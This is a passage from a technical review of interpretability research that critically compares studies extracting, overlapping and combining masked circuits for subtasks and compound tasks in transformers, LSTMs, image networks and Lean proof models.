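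Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlap more with each other, with IoUs between 0.36 and 0.42 and an IoM of around 0.60. This is clearly more than chance, since two random sets that each contained 16% of the activations would have an IoU of about 0.09, or about 0.15 if they also had to keep as much of each module as the reverse and swap circuits do. The margin over chance can be much narrower between a small circuit and a large one. The prepend circuit includes 52% of the copy circuit, but it would include 39% of a random set of activations. These comparisons are approximate because the published numbers are not quite consistent. For repeat and reverse, the circuit sizes and the IoU imply an IoM of 0.48, but the paper gives 0.39, perhaps because the researchers averaged over modules.

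Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as "largely embedded within the other circuits", but its IoM with the other nine is only 0.42 to 0.57, which is less overlap than that description suggests. The amount of overlap also doesn't match how well the circuits copy. The reverse circuit has the highest overlap but never copies correctly. The repeat circuit copies correctly 90% of the time, even though it has the lowest overlap and lacks more than half of the copy circuit.

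Of the ten operations, repeating a string comes closest to combining copying with itself, so comparing the repeat and copy circuits gives direct evidence on whether compound circuits contain their subtask circuits. The repeat circuit does what the copy circuit does, but mostly with different activations. Either the network has more than one way to copy, or the mask for copying includes activations that are needed only to work with that mask's particular constants. In both cases, the copy circuit isn't a fixed part that other circuits contain in full.

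An overlap of 0.4 between the circuits for two tasks means little on its own, because changing the replacement values can reduce the overlap between two circuits for the same task to 0.2. For copy, the mean-ablated and zero-ablated circuits have an IoU of only 0.19, compared with 0.39 between the mean-ablated circuits for copy and echo. For five of the six one-string operations, the mean-ablated and zero-ablated circuits overlap less than any two mean-ablated circuits for different one-string operations. Some of this must reflect the lower quality of the zero-ablated circuits.

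### Joining two circuits

In the last part of the experiment, Mondorf and colleagues formed unions of mean-ablated circuits. They reported five unions and tested each on the six one-string operations.

| Union | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat ∪ reverse | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| swap ∪ reverse | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |
| swap ∪ repeat | 89% | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |
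| shift ∪ echo | 94% | 46% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 56% |
| reverse ∪ echo | 54% | 6% | 0% | 80% | 27% | 15% |

The most striking result is that the union of the repeat and reverse circuits reaches 78% accuracy on echo, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit. The union of swap and repeat reverses a string correctly 56% of the time, up from 27% and 12% for the separate circuits. The union of swap and reverse reaches 33% on shift, where neither circuit alone exceeds 7%. The gain from the union of reverse and echo on swap is smaller, and the paper gives it as 31% in one place and 27% in another.

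Combining circuits can also reduce accuracy. The reverse circuit gets 96% of reversals right, but its union with the repeat circuit gets only 10%. Joining the swap and repeat circuits reduces accuracy on repeat from 86% to 0%. These losses are strange if one thinks of circuits as working parts, because each union contains both of its circuits in full. The full network also contains the whole union of repeat and reverse, yet it reverses strings almost perfectly, as the reverse circuit does alone.

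The constants explain at least part of this, since a union takes all of them from the task of the first circuit named. During training, the repeat circuit always ran with averages over repeat instructions in place of all other activations. In swap ∪ repeat, it runs with averages over swap instructions instead, and if some of those averages encode which operation to perform, they now encode the wrong one for repeat. The swap circuit keeps its usual constants, except that the activations unique to the repeat circuit have their real values again.

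The results fit this account. In all five unions, the first circuit retains more of its own task than the second does. For example, reverse ∪ echo gets 80% on reverse and only 6% on echo. But the researchers didn't report any pair in both orders, so nobody can tell from the published results how much of a union's behaviour comes from its components and how much from the constants. The order wouldn't matter with zero ablation, but they didn't report any zero-ablated unions either.

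Mondorf and colleagues tentatively suggest that the new abilities appear because adding the second circuit may shift the activations of the first towards those of the second, into a region that matches some other task the model knows. For example, adding the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit might shift the network into echoing and make it worse at repeating. This would explain both the losses and the gains. However, it doesn't predict which ability will appear, and the researchers did not test it by measuring the activations.

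### Do the unions compose anything?

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits doesn't carry out the composition of the two operations. Repeating and reversing "A B C", in either order, gives "C B A C B A", whereas echo, the operation the union gained, gives "A B C C". The other gains aren't compositions either, since shift is not a combination of swap and reverse, and reverse is not a combination of swap and repeat. In the terms of the previous section, each union joined sibling circuits and gained another sibling operation. Mondorf and colleagues tested the unions only on single operations, never on instructions such as `repeat reverse A B C`, which would require the two circuits to work in sequence.

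The repeat circuit seems to have already contained most of the ability to echo. Both operations begin by copying the string and differ only in what follows. At the tokens where the two outputs differ, the repeat circuit's faithfulness on echo instructions is 0.64, well above its 6% accuracy. Accuracy counts a correct token only if it is the most probable one, so a modest change in probabilities could turn many wrong answers into right ones. Mondorf and colleagues report only accuracies for the unions, so it is impossible to judge how much the probabilities changed.

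The zero-ablation results are more informative. Under zero ablation, the repeat circuit alone echoes correctly 55% of the time and repeats correctly only 23% of the time. Its activations differ from those of the mean-ablated circuit, so the comparison isn't exact. But if disturbing the repeating mechanism in one way makes the network echo, the union may just disturb it in another way.

Some of the other gains may depend on short strings. Swap and reverse have the same effect on any string of up to three symbols. For example, both turn "A B C" into "C B A". Shift also gives the same result on strings of two symbols. Swap and reverse also match on strings of any length when applied an even number of times, since both then return the original string. A network that swapped every string would therefore get many reversals right.

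The number of strings on which swapping and reversing give the same answer depends on the strings' lengths, which neither paper reports in enough detail. Hupkes and colleagues limit strings to five symbols, and the shortest instruction in their data has three tokens, as in `copy A B`. If lengths from two to five were equally common, the two operations would give the same answer on half of the strings, even before counting repeated applications. Swap ∪ repeat might then reach its 56% accuracy on reverse without any ability to reverse strings.

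However, the swap circuit alone could benefit from the same coincidences and gets only 27%, so adding the repeat circuit had some effect. It may have made the network more likely to swap when told to reverse, or it may have restored components that perform reversal. Separate results for strings of four and five symbols would distinguish these possibilities.

A union also keeps more of the network than either of its parts. Based on the published sizes and overlaps, repeat ∪ reverse contains about 28% to 30% of the activations, against 20% for repeat alone. The extra activations might help because they belong to the reverse circuit, or because the network works better with fewer constants in it. A random control like Sheng and Fu's would separate these explanations by adding as many random activations to the repeat circuit as the reverse circuit adds. Mondorf and colleagues report no such control,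 although *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compared circuits with random subnetworks of the same models. The append circuit is larger than this union and fails at the other two-string operations, so size can't fully explain what a circuit can do, but that doesn't show which of the added activations matter in a union.

The union may also contain much of the target's own circuit. The swap and reverse circuits have an IoM of 0.62 and are about the same size, so the swap circuit already includes about three-fifths of the reverse circuit. Adding the repeat circuit can only increase that share. If swap ∪ repeat does reverse strings, that may be because it restores most of the reverse circuit rather than because swapping and repeating together make up reversal. The researchers could have checked this by measuring how much of the target circuit each union contains and then removing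 the part that the second circuit contributed.

Six circuits can form 30 unions if order counts, but the paper presents five without explaining the choice. If the table included more unions, a few unexpected abilities might look less remarkable, or they might form a pattern that isn't visible in these five.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude cautiously that the unions suggest "some degree of modularity", and call them promising first steps. They acknowledge that their circuits may be incomplete, that the circuits depend on the replacement values, and that results from a small encoder-decoder trained on one artificial dataset may not carry over to larger models. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the circuits can be reused and combined to represent more complex capabilities. Echo is not more complex than repeat and reverse in the relevant sense, because neither operation is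 a step in it.

### The missing compound circuits

The network was trained on instructions that combine different operations, such as `reverse echo A B C`, which gives "C C B A", but Mondorf and colleagues didn't extract a circuit for any such combination. They therefore couldn't measure how much of the circuit for `reverse echo` lies in the union of the reverse and echo circuits, and a better analysis of the unions alone wouldn't show this. Their data for single operations includes repeated applications, but they report no separate results for them, so it is also unknown whether the reverse circuit handles two reversals as well as one.

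Hupkes and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such a circuit would split neatly into the circuits for its operations. They trained a similar transformer on data that left out four pairs of operations, including `swap repeat`, but included the same operations in other combinations. Its accuracy was 92% on the ordinary test set, 72% on instructions with the missing pairs, and only 53% on those with `swap repeat`. They suggest that a network may learn a frequent pair as a single unit, which works as long as the training data contains enough examples of each pair. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) likewise says that transformers tend to learn solutions to this task that don't exploit its compositional structure.

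In another test, Hupkes and colleagues had the transformer carry out an instruction one part at a time and compared the result with its answer to the whole instruction. The two matched only 54% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from the procedure, because an inner operation can produce a string longer than the five symbols allowed in the original instructions. Even so, if the network applied each operation separately, its answers should have matched more often. In a network trained in much the same way, a circuit for `reverse echo` might consist largely of activations that belong to neither the reverse circuit nor the echo circuit.

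## Can a network trained on a compound task be split into its subtasks?

Mondorf and colleagues extracted circuits for single operations and then joined them. Earlier, Csordás and colleagues (2020) and Lepori and colleagues (2023) had worked in the opposite direction, training a network on a whole task and then searching its weights for the parts that perform each subtask. Both groups found that networks often keep different functions in different weights. Csordás and colleagues also found that the networks in their experiments usually didn't reuse the same weights when they needed the same function twice.

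Both teams trained masks over individual weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that masks over neurons can mislead, because a neuron may merely carry the results of two separate computations. A zero in a weight mask sets that weight to zero, so these circuits don't use averages that might encode the task, as the mean-ablated circuits in the string-editing experiment do.

### Different functions, different weights

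Csordás and colleagues test whether a network specialises, meaning it uses different weights for very different functions, and whether it reuses weights, meaning it performs the same function with the same weights each time. They treat both properties as matters of degree. Since nobody knows how much overlap in weights to expect, they judge both mostly by how accuracy changes when they remove weights.

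To test specialisation, they trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps, to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. An extra input specifies the operation. Both operations use the same input and output units, which should encourage the network to share weights. They then learned one mask for addition and another for multiplication.

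In the feedforward network, the addition circuit got 100% of additions right and 0% of multiplications, and the multiplication circuit got 100% of multiplications and 1% of additions. Given an instruction to multiply, the addition circuit still added.

The separation looked much weaker when the researchers removed a circuit and tested the rest of the network. Without the addition circuit, the feedforward network still got 69% of multiplications right, but only 13% of additions. Without the multiplication circuit, which has 3.8 times as many weights as the addition circuit, it got 17% of multiplications and 20% of additions right. In the LSTM, removing either circuit reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. The two circuits share many weights in the input and output layers, so removing one also damages the other. A circuit that performs only one operation can therefore contain weights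 that the other operation needs.

### The same function twice

The double addition task mentioned earlier tests for reuse. A network computes $a+b$ and $c+d$ from separate inputs and sends the sums to separate outputs. A feedforward network can't use one adder for both sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other to zero. The LSTM could compute the sums one after the other. If a network had a single adder, removing the circuit for one sum would also destroy the other sum.

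| Network | Circuit removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The networks still computed the other sum almost as well as before, so they had learned addition twice. To confirm that their method could have detected a shared adder, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers could no longer distinguish the pairs. The two masks then kept nearly the same hidden weights.

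In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer part of one sum's circuit but kept all the weights in the input and output layers, including those that the masks had discarded. Accuracy was then about 90% on both sums. The hidden layers must therefore contain other routes for the sum whose circuit was removed, much like the backup component in the earlier toy network. So although the masks for the two sums share few weights, masks that included every route might share more. The researchers say they don't know what causes this behaviour.

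Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. The circuits for addition and multiplication, which use the same input and output units, overlap more than the circuits for two additions that use separate units. However, neither network in these experiments has attention, which can bring values from different places to the same component. They accept that a transformer could in principle use one multiplier for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$. It couldn't use one multiplier for both multiplications in $a \times b \times c$, where one is nested inside the other.

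### Commands in combination

SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions, here "JUMP JUMP". In one of its standard splits, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, and the test set combines it with other words. Networks trained on this split usually fail the test. To find out why, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, so that both could handle the combinations. They then learned a mask on the split's training set alone.

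Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if a network applies one rule for "twice" to every verb, the mask should keep that rule, because the training set uses it with other verbs. The masked network should then still handle "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on the test set dropped sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights that produce "JUMP". They infer that the network has separate weights for particular combinations and recognises patterns instead of applying rules. They found a similar drop on five kinds of school mathematics problem when they learned masks on easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

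This evidence is weaker than the double-addition result. For "jump", the training set only requires the network to output "JUMP". The size penalty therefore favors masks that cut any connection between "jump" and the rule for "twice", even if the full network uses that rule for every verb. The masked network would then fail in the same way. Lepori and colleagues make the related point that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a circuit that performs an operation such as "repeat". The mathematics result also has another possible explanation, which is that hard problems simply need more weights.

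### Inside and touching

Lepori and colleagues looked directly for the subtasks in networks trained on a compound task. Their main test of structural compositionality uses an odd-one-out task with the rule "inside and touching". The network turns each picture into a vector and picks the picture whose vector is least similar to the others.

After training the network on this rule, the researchers learned a mask for "inside" alone. In the data for this mask, the odd picture is the one where neither shape is inside the other, and touching no longer matters. They used the same optimiser that Mondorf and colleagues later applied to activations.

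They then gave the circuit two sets of problems. In both, the three ordinary pictures satisfy the whole rule. The odd picture in the first set shows shapes that touch but are not inside one another, so a network can find it only by detecting "inside". The odd picture in the second set shows one shape inside another without touching it, so the network has to detect "touching". Finally, they removed the circuit from the full network and gave the remainder the same problems.

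If the network has separate subroutines, the circuit alone should do better on "inside" problems in the first test, and the rest of the network should do worse on them in the second. A single template would produce no difference in either test.

The researchers did the same for "touching", which they call contact, and for two other compound rules that involve the number of shapes. They planned to test two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and an image transformer, ViT. They left out ViT because it never learned the tasks well enough. Its best accuracy was 46% on inside and contact, 54% on inside and number, and 86% on number and contact. Nearly all the other networks exceeded 99%, although one of the three ResNet50s trained on inside and contact reached only 76%.

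Every subtask passed the first test in both architectures, but the second test was harder. The table shows where removing a subtask's circuit harmed performance on one kind of problem significantly more than on the other (at the 5% level).

| Compound rule | Subtask | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No | Yes |
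| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| Number and contact | Number | No | No |

Lepori and colleagues also trained BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, to find the odd sentence out of four. In one version, the three ordinary sentences each have a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the odd one the subject and verb disagree. The subtasks are detecting whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. Another version pairs pronouns such as "himself" with the nouns they refer to. The second test was significant for subjects, pronouns and nouns, but not for verbs.

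Of the 16 combinations of network, task and subtask, 8 passed both tests. The exact significance levels are unreliable because there were only three trained networks for each task. Lepori and colleagues describe their evidence as substantial and add that most models don't decompose tasks perfectly. However, ResNet50 failed the second test on the inside-and-contact task, which they use to explain the idea.

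In the language tasks, removing a circuit had a selective effect more reliably when training started from a pretrained BERT-Small, and the results varied less between runs. But two of the three pretrained models failed to learn the singular version of the pronoun task, reaching accuracies of about 65%. Pretraining ResNet50 on the pictures had no clear benefit.

### Why removing "number" had little effect

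In the networks trained on number and contact, removing the contact circuit mainly harmed performance on contact, but removing the number circuit did not affect either subtask significantly more than the other. Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 detects contact with a small, modular circuit and number in a more diffuse way.

The sizes of the circuits don't fit this description well. In two of the three ResNet50s, the contact circuits contain 31% to 42% of the weights that the mask covers, and the number circuits contain at most 2.5%. In the third, the contact circuit is smaller, with 4% of these weights to the number circuit's 9%. In all three Wide ResNet50s, the contact circuits contain at least 17% of the weights and the number circuits less than 2%.

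The number circuits are therefore small and sufficient, but removing them from most of these networks does not selectively impair number detection. Backup circuits that the mask discarded would explain this. In that case, number might be no less modular than contact, but the circuits found would be incomplete. Lepori and colleagues could have tested this by removing the first number circuit and training a second mask on what remained.

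### Can a mask create a function?

Training a mask is a form of learning, so the result may be something the network didn't contain before. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, took networks with random weights, trained only a mask, and obtained circuits that performed their task with nontrivial accuracy. The weights were untrained, so the masks must have produced the function by choosing which weights to delete.

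Csordás and colleagues reply that they trained their masks on data from the original task, which the network could already solve, so the easiest way to do well was to keep the existing solution. They also tested masking only half of a network's layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly in every case except a very large feedforward network on double addition, and a smaller version of that network behaved normally.

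The objection is more serious for Lepori and colleagues, because they trained their masks on a new task. The original network had learned to treat a picture as odd if the shapes didn't touch, but the mask for "inside" had to make the network ignore touching. A network with a single template might pass the first test if the mask deleted whatever made the template sensitive to touching. The circuit would then detect "inside", although the intact network never computes "inside" separately.

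To check for this, Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on random, untrained networks, which also passed the first test. For ResNet50, the circuits from trained and random networks did not differ significantly on this test for any of the six subtasks. The first test therefore provides almost no evidence about what ResNet50 has learned.

The comparison with random models supported the second test more than the first. Removing a circuit from a random ResNet50 left it at chance on both kinds of problem, and the trained ResNet50s differed significantly from the random ones for the same three subtasks as in the table. In random BERT models, removing a circuit often had the opposite of the expected effect, and the trained models differed from them on all four subtasks. For verbs, however, the trained models showed no significant effect themselves, even though they differed from the random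 ones.

But a random network is a weak control. It has never learned the task, so it has little accuracy to lose, and it can hardly lose one ability while keeping the other. A stronger control would remove random sets of weights, equal in size and from the same layers, from the trained network to test whether one subtask is just easier to disrupt than the other. Lepori and colleagues report no such control.

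They also selected their masks with the second test in mind. For each network and subtask, they tried 24 combinations of settings. Among the combinations whose circuits reached 90% on their own task, they chose the one whose circuits had the most selective effect on validation data when removed. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again. Selecting masks this way is reasonable for finding out whether a modular circuit exists somewhere in the network, but it exaggerates how modular a typical circuit is.

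The controls therefore partly answer the objection. If a mask had created a new function from unrelated weights, removing those weights should not eliminate one ability and spare the other. Where removal did have this effect, the intact network probably relied on those weights mainly for one subtask. For inside and contact in ResNet50, the evidence doesn't rule out a template.

### Later work

The two studies' results are compatible because they concern different properties, although *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes them together as mixed evidence on modularity. Both teams found some separation between different functions, but only Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network reuses a function. A network could use separate circuits to detect "inside" and "touching" and still learn a second "inside" detector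 for another task.

Researchers still train masks, and some have changed the method in ways that are relevant to the objection. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) uses masks to find circuits that compute an intermediate value, and its results agree with those of causal abstraction analysis, which replaces activations instead of deleting weights. DiscoGP, the mask-learning method mentioned earlier, includes the removal test in its training objective. According to *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), the mask has to reproduce the model's behaviour, stay small, and leave a remainder that performs poorly. This should make backups harder to overlook, but it also means that the remainder's poor performance is no longer independent evidence for the circuit.

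In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about zeroing. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the more faithful one also better matched the full model's answers on new prompts, when activations from other prompts replaced the excluded ones. On a task about comparing years, the more faithful circuit was the poorer match in 4% of pairs when they measured faithfulness with activations from other prompts, and in 53% when they measured it with zeros. They zeroed connections between components, not single weights, but a trained mask could also score well because it works well with the zeros.

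Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, identify each task's weights without training a mask. They trained a small feedforward network to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same inputs, with separate outputs for each. They then zeroed each weight in turn, measured how much each output changed, and kept the most important quarter of each layer's weights for each task. Because no optimiser searches for a combination of weights that works, this method is much less likely to create a function the network didn't already have. It can still miss backups, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

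They found that specialisation depended on a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The last hidden layer scored 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one, on a measure that is higher when each weight matters to fewer tasks. The first layer remained largely shared. This fits Csordás and colleagues' view that shared inputs encourage shared weights and separate outputs encourage separate ones, although separate outputs produced little specialisation without the penalty.

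Shi and colleagues also computed $a(a+b)$ by running the circuit for $a+b$ and feeding its result, together with $a$, into the circuit for $ab$. With stronger penalties, the chain was at least as accurate as the full network. But the researchers rounded the intermediate value to zeros and ones and encoded it as an ordinary input, so the multiplication circuit never had to process a value in the form the network would use internally. They did not test whether the network's own circuit for $a(a+b)$ computes $a+b$ as an intermediate step.

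## Do compound tasks need components that their subtask circuits lack?

Testing whether a compound task needs components of its own requires extracting circuits for the task and its subtasks from the same network. Mondorf et al. and Lepori et al. had only subtask circuits. Sheng and Fu extracted both kinds from transformers that write proof steps in Lean. They counted the bridge nodes, the components of a compound circuit that lie in none of its subtask circuits, and then removed them to see which abilities got worse.

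### Proofs with one rule and with two

Each prompt states a goal and lists hypotheses, each of which proves one proposition. The model must write the next tactic, the command that moves the proof forward. The table shows one subtask (AND) and one compound task (AND-OR).

| Task | Hypotheses | Goal | Correct tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | `h_p : p`, `h_q : q`, `h_d : d` | $p \land q$ | `exact And.intro h_p h_q` |
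| AND-OR | `h_p : p`, `h_q : q`, `h_d : d` | $(p \land q) \lor r$ | `exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)` |

`And.intro` combines proofs of $p$ and $q$ into a proof of "$p$ and $q$". `Or.inl` proves an "or" statement from a proof of its left side. It is needed here because no hypothesis proves $r$. The hypothesis `h_d` is a distractor. A program generates the prompts with random names and distractors, so a model gains little by memorising them.

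The other three subtasks are OR-L and OR-R, in which the model proves "$p$ or $q$" from its left or right side, and ID, in which it only has to name the hypothesis that already proves the goal. Sheng and Fu compared the circuit for each of the five compound tasks with the circuits for two subtasks.

| Compound task | Goal | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | $(p \land q) \lor r$ | AND, OR-L |
| OR-AND | $(p \lor q) \land r$ | AND, OR-L |
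| AND-OR-AND | $(p \land q) \lor (r \land s)$ | AND, OR-L |
| NESTED-AND | $(p \land q) \land r$ | AND, ID |
| NESTED-OR | $(p \lor q) \lor r$ | OR-L, ID |

Unlike a chain $g(f(x))$, these tasks let the model start the outer step before it finishes the inner one. It writes its answer one token at a time, outer rule first, so it can write `Or.inl` before it has worked out the inner proof. It has to recognise which rule belongs at which position, but it may never hold a finished proof of "$p$ and $q$" in its activations.

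### Three ways to start reinforcement learning

The main models have eight layers and about 416 million parameters. Some are ordinary dense models, and the others are weight-sparse, meaning training forces 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights to be zero. Sheng and Fu used sparse models because their circuits tend to be smaller and easier to inspect. They trained three models with different random seeds at each sparsity level.

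Training had two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the models learned from 5 billion tokens of examples with correct answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes eight answers to each prompt and training favours the better ones. All prompts in the second stage were compound tasks. The runs differed only in what the model had learned from before:

- The curriculum start began with subtasks alone, mixed in compound tasks gradually, and used all nine tasks for the last 40% of supervised training.
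- The subtask-only start used the four subtasks.
- The compound-only start used the five compound tasks.

The researchers repeated this comparison with two sets of training data. The moderate set varied the prompts with extra distractors, long names and goals stated first, and the extensive set added compact and relabelled formats.

For the bridge fractions, the researchers learned masks over MLP neurons and attention output channels. The model's dimensions imply 81,920 of these components. As in earlier mask-learning methods, a penalty discouraged large circuits during training. But the researchers then chose the mask with the highest accuracy and used size only to break ties, so a circuit could include many components that contributed little to its accuracy.

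### Bridge fractions and gains in accuracy

The table gives averages over all sparsity levels and seeds. The circuit size is the compound circuit's share of all components.

| Data | Start | Compound accuracy before RL | Compound accuracy after RL | Circuit size | Bridge fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Curriculum | 43.83% | 68.47% | 51% | 0.343 |
| Moderate | Subtask-only | – | 4.27% | 77% | 0.054 |
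| Moderate | Compound-only | 36.36% | 50.56% | 72% | 0.021 |
| Extensive | Curriculum | 46.73% | 78.00% | 67% | 0.161 |
| Extensive | Subtask-only | – | 5.59% | 78% | 0.023 |
| Extensive | Compound-only | 39.69% | 57.80% | 71% | 0.028 |

The models in the two curriculum conditions gained the most from reinforcement learning (24.64 and 31.27 percentage points) and also had the highest bridge fractions. No other condition had a bridge fraction above 0.054. Sheng and Fu call this a directional pattern because the association rests on only two conditions. Of those two, the condition with the larger gain had less than half the bridge fraction of the other.

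The other four conditions are poor comparisons. The subtask-only models fail at least 94% of compound problems even after reinforcement learning, so a low bridge fraction in their compound circuits doesn't show that they reuse their subtask circuits.

The compound-only models have the opposite problem, because their subtask circuits are for tasks they can hardly do. After reinforcement learning with the moderate data, they averaged 29.74% over all nine tasks and 50.56% on the compound tasks, which implies that they solved only about 4% of the subtasks. The same calculation gives about 3% with the extensive data. These models can often prove "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" but almost never "$p$ and $q$" on its own, which suggests that they learned the compound answers without learning separately usable rules.

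Circuit size is another confound. Suppose a compound circuit and its two subtask circuits are random sets that each contain a share $s$ of all components. The expected bridge fraction is $(1-s)^2$, the chance that a component lies outside both subtask circuits. With the circuit sizes in the table, this gives 0.24 and 0.11 for the curriculum models and 0.05 to 0.08 for the others. The curriculum models' measured values, 0.343 and 0.161, are higher than this, but chance alone would still give these models the highest bridge fractions. The calculation is rough because it assumes that subtask circuits are as large as compound ones.

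### Removing the bridge nodes

Sheng and Fu tested whether the bridge nodes matter by replacing the nodes' activations with averages over examples from all nine tasks, leaving the rest of the model intact. They counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly when given the correct tokens before it.

They did this in four models with the same random seed. The two reinforcement-learning models were trained on the original, narrower data, and the two supervised models were trained on the moderate set, without any reinforcement learning. None of the four belongs to the conditions in the previous table. Each cell below gives compound accuracy before and after ablation, with the number of bridge nodes in brackets.

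| Task | RL, 75% sparse | RL, dense | Supervised, 75% sparse | Supervised, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | 1.000 → 0.930 (3,726) | 0.535 → 0.535 (53,950) | 0.855 → 0.855 (27,581) | 0.535 → 0.535 (49,228) |
| OR-AND | 0.995 → 0.940 (3,080) | 0.990 → 0.770 (3,463) | 0.995 → 0.985 (6,752) | 1.000 → 0.620 (3,850) |
| AND-OR-AND | 0.990 → 0.460 (20,415) | 0.535 → 0.045 (51,407) | 0.850 → 0.845 (28,560) | 0.535 → 0.360 (46,898) |
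| NESTED-AND | 0.995 → 0.405 (6,675) | 0.995 → 0.990 (2,694) | 0.995 → 0.000 (18,013) | 0.995 → 0.000 (12,286) |
| NESTED-OR | 0.975 → 0.295 (20,509) | 0.300 → 0.300 (54,391) | 0.700 → 0.700 (30,362) | 0.305 → 0.300 (50,724) |

In the sparse reinforcement-learning model, compound accuracy fell from 0.975–1.000 to 0.295–0.940, while subtask accuracy stayed at 0.995 or above. The bridge nodes therefore contribute to all five compound tasks in this model, though only slightly to AND-OR and OR-AND.

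The preserved subtask accuracy is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose subtask circuits that kept subtask accuracy high with everything else ablated, and bridge nodes are by definition outside those circuits. Ablating the bridge nodes removes only some of the components already ablated in that test, so it should do little harm to the subtasks, whatever the bridge nodes do.

Results from the other models are mixed. In 9 of the 20 cases, ablation lowered compound accuracy by no more than one percentage point. In the dense reinforcement-learning model, the bridge nodes for AND-OR make up about two-thirds of all components, but removing them didn't change accuracy. In the dense supervised model, removing 12,286 components reduced NESTED-AND accuracy from 0.995 to zero.

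The tasks that the models do worst have the largest sets of bridge nodes. All nine cases with accuracy below 0.9 before ablation have more than 27,000 bridge nodes, while the other eleven have fewer than 21,000. Removing the bridge nodes had almost no effect in seven of those nine cases. Many of the nodes in those seven sets were probably unnecessary, and the size penalty failed to eliminate them. A high bridge fraction can therefore reflect an inefficient mask as well as a need for additional components.

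### Are the shared components more important?

Removing thousands of components might harm a difficult task more than an easy one, whichever components are removed. To control for this, Sheng and Fu drew equal-sized subsets of bridge and non-bridge nodes, matched by layer, type and the score the mask gave them. The score determines whether a component enters the compound circuit, so the matched non-bridge nodes should be ones that the compound circuit shares with a subtask circuit.

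In the sparse reinforcement-learning model, non-bridge nodes mattered far more than bridge nodes. Removing 5,010 bridge nodes left accuracy on NESTED-OR at 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the random draw, while removing 5,010 non-bridge nodes reduced accuracy to zero on NESTED-OR and both of its subtasks. On the other four tasks, compound accuracy was at most 0.085 without the non-bridge subset and at least 0.79 without the bridge subset.

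This result supports the view that compound tasks depend on the components of their subtask circuits. But it doesn't show that the model applies the subtask's rule when solving the compound task, because any component needed to write Lean at all would give the same result.

The researchers also computed how selectively each subset harmed the compound task. With $\Delta_C$ for the loss of compound accuracy and $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ for the losses on the two subtasks, they define

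$$S = \Delta_C - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2), \qquad R = S_{\text{bridge}} - S_{\text{non-bridge}} .$$

A positive $R$ means that removing bridge nodes harms the compound task more selectively than removing non-bridge nodes does. In the sparse reinforcement-learning model, $R$ was between 12 and 17 percentage points for AND-OR-AND and the two nested tasks, about zero for AND-OR, and −11 for OR-AND.

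A high $R$ doesn't always mean that the bridge nodes matter. For NESTED-OR in the dense reinforcement-learning model, $R$ is 70 points, although removing all the bridge nodes left accuracy unchanged. The model started at 0.300 on that task and near 1.000 on its subtasks. If removing the non-bridge nodes reduces all these accuracies to zero, the compound task loses 30 points and the subtasks lose 100, so $S = -70$ for the non-bridge subset. $R$ is then 70 even if removing the bridge nodes has no effect. Sheng and Fu warn that $R$ can be positive when the effect of the bridge nodes is small, and they publish the raw accuracies for the sparse reinforcement-learning model alongside it.

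### Keeping only the subtask circuits

A more direct test of assembly is to run the compound task with everything ablated except the union of its subtask circuits. Sheng and Fu did this for dense and 75%-sparse models and measured how many target predictions the network retained, averaged over the five tasks and three seeds. As controls, they kept either a union of other subtask circuits, chosen for low overlap with the task's own, or matched random components.

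| Model | Right subtask circuits | Other subtask circuits | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.926 | 0.774 | 0.298 |
| 75% sparse | 0.920 | 0.722 | 0.332 |

The union of the right circuits retained more than 90% of the predictions without any bridge nodes. This is better evidence than the string-editing experiment that subtask circuits can be recombined, because the union performs a task that really combines its subtasks, and the researchers compared it with controls.

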